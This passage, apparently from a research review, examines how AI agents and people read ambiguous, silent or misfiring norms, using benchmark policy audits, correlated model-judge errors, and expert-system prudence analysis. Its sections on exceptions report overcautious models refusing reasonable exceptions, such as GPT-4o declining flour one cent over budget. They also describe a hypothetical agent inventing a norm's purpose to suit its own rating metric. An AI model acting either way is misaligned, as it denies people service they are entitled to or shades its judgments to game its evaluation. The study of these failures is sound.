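Cao's audit of the airline and retail policies works in the opposite direction. It looks for ambiguities in the text before anyone sees how the models behave. Cao put four questions to every clause, with the help of AI tools:

- Scope: does the clause cover this situation at all?
- Boundary: does it deal with edge cases, such as a customer who declines to pay a price difference?
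- Composition: does it combine with other clauses in only one way?
- Assumption: does it depend on something that it doesn't state?

This produced 17 ambiguities, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Cao sorts loopholes into five categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy does not mention the situation | The dead man's radio | 4 |
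| Silent on edge | A clause covers the topic but leaves out a boundary | The lamp on day 40 | 6 |
| Implicit precondition | A clause relies on a concept that the policy does not define | "Delivery" to a neighbour | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity | Two clear clauses may or may not work in sequence | Upgrading a ticket in order to change the flight | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear clauses disagree | The unopened cheese | 0 |

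The count excludes the only conflict Cao found because the answer key for the affected task was wrong under any reading of the policy, so the fault was in the test rather than the policy.

The second stage examined four attempts at each task by each of three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. A task counts as affected if an agent relied on a particular clause, the clause is ambiguous or silent, and a competent employee could have defended the same decision. Seven of the 50 airline tasks met all three conditions. The models succeeded 37% of the time on those seven, compared with 51% on the others. Their results also varied more between attempts. The variance of a model's four results is 0 if they all agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.110 on the affected tasks, 1.62 times the average of 0.068 on the others.

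In the upgrade case, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets every customer change cabin. GPT-5's reply to a customer allowed a flight change only after an upgrade to economy. Under Kimi's interpretation, the ban still applied after the upgrade. The policy doesn't specify whether an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy, so its wording supports both interpretations.

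In the retail setting, none of the 114 tasks was affected, although the policy there is also ambiguous in places. For example, it allows one modification per order without explaining whether a failed attempt counts. The software enforces one reading, because modifying an order changes its status and the tools then reject further changes. No agent can act on the other reading, so someone comparing the models' behaviour would see no disagreement and might conclude that the wording was clear.

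Cao's evidence is limited. It covers two policies from one benchmark, and the airline policy is both more complicated and less protected by software, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Only seven tasks are affected, and most of the gap in success comes from GPT-5, which scored 32% on those tasks and 65% on the others, while the other two models lost only about five points. The classification also depends on one author's judgement of what a competent employee could defend. Some outside support comes from the benchmark's maintainers, who independently revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list. Cao puts the chance of such an overlap at 1.6% if the two selections were unrelated. However, the maintainers did not change the policy text. To deal with the upgrade question, they had the simulated customer ask for the upgrade in one task and refuse it in another.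 Cao calls these opposite rulings on the same clause, which is a little strong, since no ruling is needed when the customer refuses the upgrade.

Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, also began with the text, but they had a better way to confirm what they found. They studied the standards for 5G mobile networks, where equipment from different manufacturers has to work together. The standards define each message's format formally and describe in prose what a device should do on receiving it. Dang and colleagues treat a situation as a device's current state plus an incoming message, and ask how many next states the prose allows. If it allows one, the standard settles the situation. If it allows none, there is a gap (silence), and if it allows two or more, there is a fork (ambiguity). Gaps and forks that make no observable difference,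 like the neighbour's parcel on day 20, don't count.

A language model searched 36 procedures for gaps and forks, answering narrow questions about one step or sequence at a time. Of the 197 cases that one model proposed, 185 were confirmed, either because two experts both accepted them or because a review of existing code found that programmers had resolved them differently. Dang and colleagues also tested proposals from three language models on two independently written programs that implement the standards, and found 60 cases in which the programs behaved differently. In one, the network tells a base station to release several of a phone's data sessions, one of which no longer exists. The standard has no rule for this. One program releases the remaining sessions, while the other rejects the message and disconnects the phone.

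Comparing two finished programs can reveal where the wording is open, because writing a program requires choosing what the code does even when the wording leaves a question unsettled. But when two programs differ, one of them may simply have a bug. Before running the programs, Dang and colleagues looked for a rule that settles the situation, which guards against mistaking a bug for an ambiguity. The method can't measure how many ambiguities it missed, and they report no such figure. The three models had only 5% to 17% of the gaps in common, depending on how strictly the findings are matched, so pooling their findings uncovers many more gaps than keeping only those on which they agree.

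### Splits that have other causes

Interpreters can disagree about a clear norm, most often because one of them made a mistake. In one of the compensation tasks in Cao's audit, none of Kimi's four attempts reached a decision on compensation, because three failed after repeated tool errors and the fourth lacked data. Mistral compensated a customer after believing a false claim to Gold membership. In another task, Mistral stated a restriction correctly and then broke it. A detector that only compares outcomes would count all of these as signs of ambiguity.

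Differing values are a second source of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues looked at answers that differed by at least four points from those of nine or more of the other eleven models. When a grieving user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of their late father, three Claude models declined to write as him. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 each named one. The models had different ideas of what is proper or, in the second case, some of them ignored political neutrality. Vague wording had little to do with either split. Even two models from the same company can disagree for reasons unrelated to any norm. Claude 4 Opus blocked a request for a synthetic biology study plan that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Opus ran behind a separate filter for biological risks.

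Norms can also be written to leave a choice open. If the shop's policy allowed staff to offer a voucher to a disappointed customer, one assistant might offer it and another might not, and both would have read the policy correctly. Language models tend to mistake this freedom for a gap. When Dang and colleagues gave two of the most capable recent models whole standards without the narrow questions, the models returned 530 findings, of which only 244 were real gaps or forks. In another 185, the models flagged options that the standards were meant to allow.

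The shop can use three checks to tell these causes apart from ambiguity. It can mix in cases with a clear answer, such as the unopened lamp on day 12. If the panel splits on that one, the interpreters are at fault. It can also ask each interpreter which norm decided the case and how they read it, since "delivery means the courier's handover" and "I misread the date" call for different responses. Finally, it can spell out one reading of the doubtful word and ask again, much as He and colleagues did with their rewritten rules. If the split disappears, the wording caused it. Otherwise, the cause is probably something else.

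### Panels that agree for the wrong reason

Unanimity is harder to check, because nothing draws attention to it. In one task involving the airline policy's compensation clause, GPT-5 read the clause strictly in all four attempts and withheld the money, while Mistral read it leniently in two of its four. Someone who had sampled only GPT-5 would have measured 0 bits and concluded that the clause was clear. Repeated samples from one model mostly show how consistently that model reads a text, and may show little about how others would read it.

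Using several models helps, but less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A panel of the best available models may therefore be the least varied one.

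Law shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Out of about 1,000 items, all nine were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been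 independent, they would have been expected to all be wrong on less than one item. If the nine gave the same wrong answer each time, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were mistaken.

These experiments used questions with correct answers, and an ambiguous norm doesn't have one. Applying their results to norms is therefore an analogy, but a reasonable one, because whatever leads models to the same wrong answer could also lead them to the same reading of a vague word. For example, He and colleagues found that all five of their judge models tended to read rules broadly unless told otherwise. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which all five OpenAI models refused. Under the specification, models should be factually accurate, but they should also present any point of view, and no topic is off limits. These principles conflict in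 this case, but the models' identical responses did not reveal the conflict.

People share habits too. Ten shop assistants would probably all refuse the lamp on day 40, because each would silently add the same "only" to norm 1. One remedy is to make every interpreter quote the words that support the verdict, so that somebody can see that "only" does not appear in norm 1.

Another option is to take lone dissenters seriously, since the results on Colombian law suggest that one model often catches what the majority misses. This causes many false alarms. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time when failure required objections from two of Zhang and colleagues' three judges, and 49.4% when it required only one. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to make the choice, because these show how accurate the judges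 are and which mistakes they share. For the shop, these would be cases it already knows its norms do not settle, such as the parcel on day 35 and the lamp on day 40. If the panel agrees on most of them, its agreement on a new case is weak evidence that the norms cover it.

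## When a norm clearly applies but gives the wrong result

A completeness check would not flag the broken kettle, and neither would a panel of interpreters, since all of them would probably vote "forbidden". Silence shows up as a missing verdict and ambiguity as a split vote, but a misfire produces neither sign, because the problem is that the verdict doesn't serve the norm's purpose.

People have the same trouble with their own errors. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) distinguishes slips, in which an action doesn't go as planned, from mistakes, in which the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams when she means 0.5 has made a slip, and she can catch it by comparing the prescription with what she intended. If a doctor uses the wrong formula for a patient with kidney disease, he has made a mistake,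 which the same comparison won't reveal because he wrote the dose he intended. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as saying that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and that people may still argue about them after they are found.

### Rules as generalizations

Even a carefully drafted rule can give the wrong result. In his 1991 book *Playing by the Rules*, Frederick Schauer described rules as generalizations. A rule-maker wants to prevent something, finds a feature that usually goes with it, and writes the rule about that feature. One of his examples is a restaurant that bans dogs after a dog has annoyed the diners. The ban is meant to prevent annoyance, but it also keeps out a guide dog that would have slept under the table. This makes it over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover. It is also under-inclusive, because it does nothing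 about a guest who shouts into his phone all evening.

The kettle shows that norm 2 is over-inclusive. The opposite fault appears when a customer wears a coat to a wedding with the labels tucked in and returns it spotless on day 5. The coat is in original condition, so norm 1 permits the return, even though norm 2 presumably exists to stop this practice. The shop will probably hear about the kettle, because that customer has lost money and has a reason to complain, but nobody will complain about the coat.

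Schauer did not conclude that people should drop a rule whenever it misses its purpose. An agent that applied norm 2 only when it served its purpose would be applying the purpose itself, and the shop could delete the norm. Rules are useful because people follow them without reopening the question each time. This makes decisions quick and predictable, and it limits the discretion of staff whose judgement the shop doesn't trust. Following them also produces some wrong results, which a sensible rule-maker accepts in advance. A speed limit does little for safety on an empty road at three in the morning, but the authority knew that roads are sometimes empty and set a single limit anyway.

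A detector that flagged every mismatch between a norm and its purpose would therefore flag far too much, and staff would soon ignore it. The agent needs to recognize mismatches that the rule-maker did not accept and would disown. The kettle looks like one, since the shop gains little by making customers pay for a courier's carelessness. But the agent can only guess, because the shop may have considered broken deliveries and decided to refuse them.

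### Exceptions that nobody can list

The obvious fix is to write down the exceptions. Doyle recommended something like this to builders of expert systems. Experts find it hard to give a reliable number for how far a rule can be trusted, so he wanted them to name specific cases that conflict with the rule and add those to the program.

The list has no natural end, though. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem and illustrated it in 1980 with a rowing boat. To cross a river in one, a person needs oars and rowlocks, the oars must fit the rowlocks, and both must be intact. However long the list grows, anyone can think of another condition.

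An exception is itself a rule that somebody wrote with certain cases in mind, so it can also give the wrong result in other cases. If the shop adds "unless the goods arrived broken" to norm 2, the kettle can be returned. But a month later, a manufacturer might recall a toaster and tell owners to cut off the plug before sending it back. The toaster arrived intact and is now damaged, so norm 2 would still forbid the return.

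McCarthy's remedy was to have the program assume that nothing prevents the use of the boat except what follows from the facts it has. People reason this way too, since otherwise they would never cross a river. But the remedy is a closure rule applied to exceptions, so the program will miss any obstacle it has no way to learn about. To notice a misfire, an agent therefore has to look for information beyond what it needs to check the norm and its listed exceptions. It can examine the norm's purpose, the assumptions behind the norm, or what happens after it applies the norm.

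### Checking the purpose

Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, observed that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because he can reason about its justification. Clancey was working with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. One of its rules excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug stains growing teeth, but the rule didn't include that reason. A doctor who knows the reason can see that the rule makes no sense for a child who will die without the drug, while a program that has only the rule can't.

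An agent could run the check in four steps:

1. State what the norm is for, without mentioning the present case.
2. Confirm that this purpose explains the norm's ordinary verdicts.
3. Work out what happens to the purpose in the present case if the agent follows the norm, and what happens if it doesn't.
4. Flag the case if following the norm does nothing for the purpose or works against it.

The agent might write that norm 2 stops people from wearing out goods at the shop's expense. That explains why the shop refuses a scorched pan. Refusing the kettle deters nobody, since the customer did nothing to it, so the agent flags the case.

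The check can fail because the agent doesn't know the facts that matter to the norm's purpose, or the purpose itself. The wedding coat passes unless something reveals that the customer wore it. A norm can have several purposes. Norm 2 may also spare the shop from taking back goods that it can't resell, and refusing a broken kettle serves that purpose. An agent that considered only this purpose would find nothing to flag. Trained people get purposes wrong too. According to *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, junior doctors made many errors when seeking help from senior colleagues, often because they had misunderstood what a procedure or protocol was for.

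A more worrying failure is an agent that invents a purpose to suit itself. An agent that the shop rates by customer satisfaction might decide that the returns policy exists "to build trust", which would make a refund serve the purpose of every norm in it. An agent rated by how little it refunds could find an equally respectable purpose for refusing everyone. Neither agent has to lie, because a purpose described broadly enough will support almost any verdict. The second step offers some protection, since a wish to please customers can't explain why the shop has norm 2. It would be safer still for the shop to write the purpose beside each norm. The agent would then only have to interpret the purpose's wording, which is a smaller problem but not a trivial one.

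### Checking the assumptions

The second check is whether the facts that the norm-writer took for granted are true in this case. An agent can do this without a view about what the norm is for. The writer of Norm 2 assumed that goods reach the customer intact, and an agent that has this assumption on file can ask about it, or notice that the customer's message contradicts it.

On 15 January 2009, such an assumption proved false for the crew of US Airways flight 1549. According to *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, their Airbus A320 had just taken off from New York and reached 3,000 feet when it flew into a flock of Canada geese. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The crew's handbook contained a checklist called "Engine Dual Failure", which by its title plainly applied. But according to SKYbrary, the designers had assumed a failure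 above 20,000 feet, because aircraft spend most of their flying time at high altitude. Airbus told the investigators that it had not considered a checklist for low altitude, where the crew has little time before impact. The crew got through most of the first part of the three-part, three-page checklist before they had to ditch in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out.

The pilots did notice the poor fit. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, records that both realized they were flying too slowly for the best chance of restarting the engines and were too low to gain the speed in a dive. They could notice this because they could check the assumption about altitude against numbers displayed in the cockpit, whereas no instrument shows whether an unstated assumption about a kettle holds.

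But noticing this did not give the crew a better procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2010) found that the checklist "did not fully apply" but was the most applicable one in the handbook, and that the crew followed airline procedures in using it. The NTSB thought a low-altitude checklist would have been more likely to be finished, and recommended that manufacturers develop one and that airlines then adopt it. So the repair came after the accident, from people with the authority to change the norms. The crew, with about a minute to spare for reading, could only use the best norm available and keep flying the aircraft.

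This check has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to have identified the assumption, and accidents tend to come from assumptions that nobody recognized as assumptions. Airbus knew that its checklist was for high altitude, but the title in the crew's handbook referred only to the failure of both engines. Second, the agent's evidence may depend on the assumption it is checking. King Saud University's *Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of lecture slides on Reason's theory, describes how this happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open. The control panel showed only that the operators had set the valve's switch to "closed", but they took this to mean that the valve was shut. Similarly, if a shop's software ticks "dispatched in good condition" for every order, an agent cannot use that field to find out whether the kettle left the warehouse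 intact.

### Checking the result

The third check happens after the agent has acted. People write a norm expecting that following it will have a certain result, and if that result doesn't appear, the norm may not fit the case. To use this check, an agent needs to predict the result before acting, set a time by which it should appear, and have some way to observe it.

One of Reason's examples shows the value and limits of checking results. During a flu epidemic, a family doctor sees a child with a fever and fails to recognize meningitis. If the doctor tells the parents how a child with flu should look by the evening, and to come back at once if their child looks different, they can catch the mistake even though the doctor noticed nothing. This works only if they can tell the difference and the evening is early enough. If an act can't be reversed, checking its result can help only with later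 cases.

An agent also doesn't always see the results of its decisions. The customer with the kettle may never buy from the shop again, without telling anyone why. And an unexpected result doesn't always mean the norm is at fault, since a customer may protest loudly at a refusal that was right. Still, Jones and colleagues found the fault in their rescue ship's policy by looking at outcomes.

The shop could use all three checks on norm 2, in order of effort. It can ask every customer the assumption question with one line on the returns form, "Was the item damaged when it arrived?" It can save the purpose check for refusals, where norm 2 can harm a customer, though this would miss the wedding coat. And it can look through complaints once a month for unexpected results.

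### Why familiar rules win

Even an agent that could run these checks may not do so, because the norm seems to fit so well. Reason calls people "furious pattern matchers". When something unplanned happens, they look for a familiar pattern and apply the rule that goes with it. This can go wrong in three ways. They may misapply a normally good rule because they miss signs against using it, as the doctor with the feverish child did. Misfires are errors of this kind. They may also apply a bad rule, as a technician did before the Clapham rail disaster when he bent old wires back instead of removing them, or they may fail to apply a good one.

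*The "Science" of Human Error*, a University of New Mexico teaching page, sets out the finer categories from Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*. Several of them explain why people keep using a good rule where they shouldn't. A "first exception" is the first important case a person meets in which a reliable rule fails. Until then, the person has had no warning from experience, and each success has added to the rule's attraction, which Reason calls its strength. If 199 of the 200 feverish children a doctor sees in an epidemic have flu, the rule of diagnosing flu will have been right many times before the child with meningitis comes in. A doctor with less experience of flu might be more hesitant, and would do better on that one occasion.

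The case usually contains some evidence against the rule. Reason distinguishes signs, which match the rule's conditions, from countersigns, which indicate that the rule does not apply. The child's fever is a sign of flu, and a stiff neck would be a countersign. A countersign competes with signs that are more numerous and more familiar, and with irrelevant details, which Reason calls nonsigns. People can explain a countersign away or fail to notice it.

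The King Saud slides give an example from the Oyster Creek nuclear plant, also in 1979. The operators read the water level in one part of the reactor and took it to be the level around the fuel. The two levels are usually the same, but an operator had closed some valves by mistake, which cut off circulation between the two parts, and the water around the fuel was much lower than the gauge suggested. A low-level alarm sounded three minutes into the event and kept sounding. The alarm was a very clear countersign, but it contradicted a gauge that had always been right, and the operators took 30 minutes to discover the error.

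In Reason's general explanation, people who lack the information to determine what they should do fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. He considers this sensible on the whole, because someone forced to guess does well to guess whatever has worked most often. Airbus made a similar guess when it wrote its checklist for the altitude at which aircraft spend most of their time. The habit is poor only for an agent whose job includes spotting rare cases, because in those cases the usual response is wrong.

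Language models may have an equivalent weakness, because they learn from text in which common cases far outnumber rare ones. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) introduced mARC-QA, a set of medical questions designed so that the routine answer is wrong. Physicians did clearly better than the language models of the time, which were overconfident in their answers. Because the questions have correct answers, the study is better evidence about missed countersigns than about norms with a purpose.

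One remedy for both people and programs is to store a norm with its countersigns, the signs that it would give the wrong result, and check for them before applying it. The flu protocol would begin with a check for signs of meningitis, and the returns procedure with a check for damage in transit. This only helps with exceptions that somebody has already met, because no one has written a countersign for a new one.

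### What language models do with a bad result

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) reports the fullest experiment on misfires and language models. It uses ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and a request that breaks it, and varies the request over six levels. In one scenario, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived folded, rumpled, fraying, slightly torn, torn or ripped in half, depending on the level. In another, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25.

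In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered yes or no to all ten scenarios and gave a reason for each answer. Each person saw each scenario at one randomly chosen level. DiSorbo and colleagues put the same questions to thirteen models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2024 and 2025, and compared refusal rates, the share of answers that followed the policy.

Most people made the exceptions: 72.7% would take back the torn shirt, 92.3% would buy the flour at $10.01, and 83.3% would run a red light on an otherwise empty road to help someone who had fainted. Their answers also depended on how far the request went beyond the policy. When a pizza chain delivered only within ten miles, 90.6% refused a customer 15 miles beyond the limit, but only about 40% refused one a hundredth of a mile beyond it.

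The models mostly refused at every level. The difference from people was statistically significant in all 60 combinations of scenario and level for OpenAI's models, 58 for Claude, 55 for Llama and 48 for Gemini, whose models were the most flexible. In the shirt scenario, Claude's refusals first fell and then rose as the level changed, which is hard to explain under any reading of the policy.

The scenarios are misfires in different senses. Refusing the torn shirt makes a customer pay for damage she didn't do. The pizza chain set its limit knowing that some customers would live just outside it, which is the kind of wrong result that Schauer thinks a rule-maker accepts. The people in the study seem to have felt the difference, since far more of them overlooked the extra cent than the extra hundredth of a mile. Their answers are evidence of what laypeople find reasonable, not of what the shirt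 company or the pizza chain wanted, and DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that specialists might keep closer to policy. All ten scenarios also test over-inclusive norms, where making an exception means granting something the policy refuses. None resembles the wedding coat, where a model would have to notice that it should hesitate to say yes.

#### The single cent

At least one of the models noticed something unusual and still refused to buy, justifying the refusal differently depending on the kind of reasoning it was told to use. DiSorbo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to decide about the $10.01 flour by weighing consequences. It acknowledged that "the difference is only one cent" but declined to buy because the friend might be upset or feel ignored. Told to reason from virtues, it mentioned the cent again and refused for the sake of integrity. Told to reason from duties, it refused because the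 friend's instruction was a duty.

An agent may therefore refuse because it fails to see that the norm gives a bad result, or because it sees this but regards the norm as binding anyway. The second reason may not be a fault if nobody has given the agent authority to depart from the norm. GPT-4o ended its answer about consequences by proposing to tell the friend about the price, which is reasonable for an errand-runner. The experiment recorded only yes or no, so the proposal couldn't count in GPT-4o's favor. An agent that would have flagged the torn shirt and sent it to a manager couldn't show this either.

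A granted return is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the problem with norm 2 or may simply be lenient. To measure whether a model notices such problems, an experimenter would have to ask a separate question, such as whether the policy's author would want its verdict, and include cases in which the answer is yes.

#### What changed the answers

Asking the models to reason harder had little effect. Naming an ethical framework in the prompt left most refusals in place. Requiring GPT-4o-mini to work through explicit reasoning steps first reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

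Fine-tuning (further training on examples) had a much larger effect. DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the human answers, once with only the yes or no and once with the person's explanation added. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Version of the model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
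| Fine-tuned on yes or no | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuned on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations were critical only for GPT-4o, although the paper's summary describes them as critical in general. GPT-4o learned more from 50 answers with explanations than from 303 without them, while Gemini did slightly better without explanations. The GPT-4o comparison is also a little uneven, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, and one version covers four scenarios while the other covers five.

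The last row is the most interesting for an agent that has to recognize new exceptions, because a model trained on one scenario moved closer to people on scenarios it had not seen in training. To test whether the models had just learned to refuse less, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the levels, comparing a model's answers at one level with people's answers at another. The match got worse, so the models had learned something about when people make exceptions, such as the difference between one cent and fifteen dollars.

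That is still a change in decisions, but better noticing may explain little of it. GPT-4o already mentioned the one-cent difference before training. After training, it mentioned the difference again ("It's only a penny more") and bought the flour. The trained models' explanations also came to resemble people's very closely on a statistical measure of text similarity, but imitating how people write would have the same effect.

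The measure penalizes an assistant for always doing what most people would do. At a hundredth of a mile over the limit, four people in ten refused to deliver the pizza, so an assistant that delivered it every time would score as 40 points away from the human rate. To score well, a model has to vary its choices as a crowd does, which no shop wants from its agent.

### A prompt that separates the rule from the intent

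Fine-tuning needs data and money, so Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar effect from instructions alone. His Rule-Intent Distinction prompt gives a model four steps:

1. Identify the user's underlying goal and the explicit rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, which safety, law or ethics seems to make inviolable, or as a soft guideline, such as a budget or preference.
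3. Compare the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it.
4. Decide, and justify the decision by the classification and the comparison.

Khan tested the prompt on 20 scenarios with a single model, GPT-4o. The model made the decision he regarded as right in 19 scenarios with the prompt, 16 without it, and 15 when told only to think step by step. In a scenario about a return without a receipt, step-by-step reasoning led the model to refuse the return, which it had accepted without any added instruction.

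This evidence is weak, because a difference of three or more scenarios out of 20 would turn up about a third of the time even if the new prompt and the plain question were equally good. Khan, the sole author, also fixed the right answers in advance himself, without a panel like the 303 people. His scenarios may have been easier than DiSorbo and colleagues', since the same model scored 16 out of 20 on his with the plain question but refused nearly everything in their study.

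In one scenario, an employee's laptop costs $1,501.50 and the budget is $1,500. The model described the budget as "strict", then in the next step classified it as a soft guideline because the excess was so small, and bought the laptop. Most people would probably agree with that decision, but the model learned nothing about the budget between the two steps. It inferred that the rule was flexible from the size of the breach. The prompt also asks for the purpose of the task, which was to get the employee a laptop, but not for the purpose of the budget, which was presumably to limit spending on such tasks. Comparing a norm with the goal it restrains tends to make the norm look like an obstacle. The second step would be a proper purpose check if the prompt asked what the budget is for.

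The prompt "failed" only one scenario, in which a user asks a home assistant to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had marked yes as the right answer, since people do this all the time, but the model classified the rule against disabling safety devices as a hard constraint and refused. Khan then calls the refusal more desirable than his original answer. He may be right, but a rule against disabling smoke detectors exists to protect people from fires, and a detector that nobody can maintain protects them less.

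## Expert systems that warn about unfamiliar cases

A shop can store countersigns only for exceptions it has already met. In the 1990s, a group of researchers, most of them in Australia, looked for a way to make a program ask for help whenever a case contained something new, even if nobody had listed it.

They were working on expert systems, which have a fault known as brittleness. When such a program reaches the limit of its knowledge, it still produces an answer as usual. The group's example, which they suspected was apocryphal, is a program that concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant, because its knowledge doesn't include the fact that only women can be. This is a misfire, because the rule's conditions match his results.

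Completeness checks do little about this in practice, as Compton, Preston and colleagues argued in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (1996). Most possible combinations of medical results never occur, and experts asked to rule on one they have never seen tend to speculate. Compton and colleagues therefore wrote no rules for such combinations and had the program warn the user if one appeared. They called this behaviour prudence, and later researchers call the method prudence analysis.

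### Ripple-down rules

The method needs a rule base that records which rules decided which cases. The researchers already had one in ripple-down rules, which grew out of frustration with maintaining an older medical expert system in Sydney. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains them with animals. An expert has entered the rule that an animal that croaks is a frog, and the program then classifies a croaking toad as a frog. The expert leaves the frog rule unchanged and picks a feature that distinguishes the toad from the frog that prompted the rule, such as its black spots. She then adds an exception under which a croaking animal with black spots is a toad. The program stores the toad with the exception, so an expert who makes the next correction at that point has to distinguish the new case from the toad.

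Each correction therefore affects only cases that reach the rule that gave the wrong verdict. A case's rule path is the sequence of rules it satisfies on the way to its verdict. The toad's path runs through the frog rule and then the exception. Because nobody edits or deletes the rules on a path, the cases that followed it last year are still a reasonable sample of the cases it covers.

### How the warnings work

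Prudence analysis adds a memory to each rule path:

1. For every property of a case, the program keeps the values that have occurred so far on that path. For a number, it keeps only the lowest and the highest. Together these values form the path's reference set.
2. When a new case arrives, the rules produce a verdict by some path.
3. The program compares each value in the case with the reference set of that path. If any value is new, it attaches a warning to the verdict.
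4. An expert looks at the case. If the verdict is right, the program adds the new value to the reference set and will not warn about that value on that path again.
5. If the verdict is wrong, the expert adds an exception. The exception gets its own reference set, which at first holds only the values of this one case.

The comparison covers every property that the program records, including those that no rule mentions. Someone only has to exclude properties that are unique to each case, such as an order number, because they would make every case trigger a warning.

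Suppose the shop runs its three norms on an engine of this kind, and its returns form records the days since delivery, the price, the weight and the carrier. After six months, every return accepted under norm 1 has weighed between 0.1 and 12 kilograms and gone out by post or courier. Then a customer asks on day 10 to return an unplayed piano, which weighs 230 kilograms and came by freight. Norm 1 permits the return, but the weight and the carrier are both new for that norm, so the program attaches a warning and a member of staff reviews the request. She may notice that whoever wrote norm 1 was thinking of goods that a customer can carry to a post office.

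If she allows the piano to be returned anyway, the reference set for norm 1 expands to cover weights up to 230 kilograms and to include freight. A 90-kilogram wardrobe returned a month later will probably pass without a warning, although the shop has never considered one, because the stored range doesn't record the gaps between past cases.

If she rejects the verdict, she can add an exception to norm 1 that bars returns of goods sent by freight. The only case recorded for that exception is a piano, at a single price, on day 10. When the wardrobe arrives on day 4, the program refuses it but also warns, because the wardrobe differs from the piano in nearly every respect. New rules therefore produce many warnings at first and fewer as staff confirm the rules' verdicts.

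The same procedure can catch the broken kettle, provided that the form has a box for goods that arrived damaged. If staff have used norm 2 to refuse only goods that customers damaged, "arrived damaged: yes" is a new value for that norm. COVER's check for unused inputs might also report the box, but someone would then have to work out why it mattered. Prudence analysis gives its warning while staff are dealing with an actual customer. But if a hurried member of staff confirms the refusal, "yes" joins the reference set and the next broken kettle is refused without a warning.

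A warning shows that a case is unfamiliar, but not that the norms fail to cover it. For example, if the returns form records colour, the first return of a purple lamp triggers a warning even if the returns policy covers lamps of any colour. The more general novelty scores that people compute for machine-learning models have the same limitation.

### How many errors the warnings caught

In an early study, the group rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand with this method. Every error the program made came with a warning. The warnings were needless in about 40% of cases, partly because the data came from a large pathology service and included many results unrelated to the thyroid conditions the system was meant to diagnose.

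Compton and colleagues replaced the human expert with a simulated one so that they could test the method on more cases than a person could work through. A machine-learning program first derived a set of rules from the data. The system then started with no rules and took the cases one by one. Whenever its verdict was wrong, the simulated expert compared the case with the one stored with the faulty rule, picked out differences that the machine-learned rules also relied on, and used them to write an exception. The researchers repeated this with the cases in four different random orders.

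The largest dataset contained 21,822 thyroid tests, each with 32 properties and one of 60 possible interpretations. The other two covered a chess endgame and finished tic-tac-toe boards. The researchers ran the simulation on the thyroid data in two ways. The simulated expert corrected every error in the first version, and only errors that came with a warning in the second, which is closer to how people would want to use the system.

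| Data | Reference sets kept for each | Errors corrected | Errors without a warning | Undetected errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | Rule path | All | 8% | 0.2% |
| Thyroid | Rule path | Only those with a warning | 14% | 0.4% |
| Thyroid | Conclusion | All | 52% | 1.4% |
| Chess | Rule path | All | 19% | 0.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe | Rule path | All | 28% | 1.5% |

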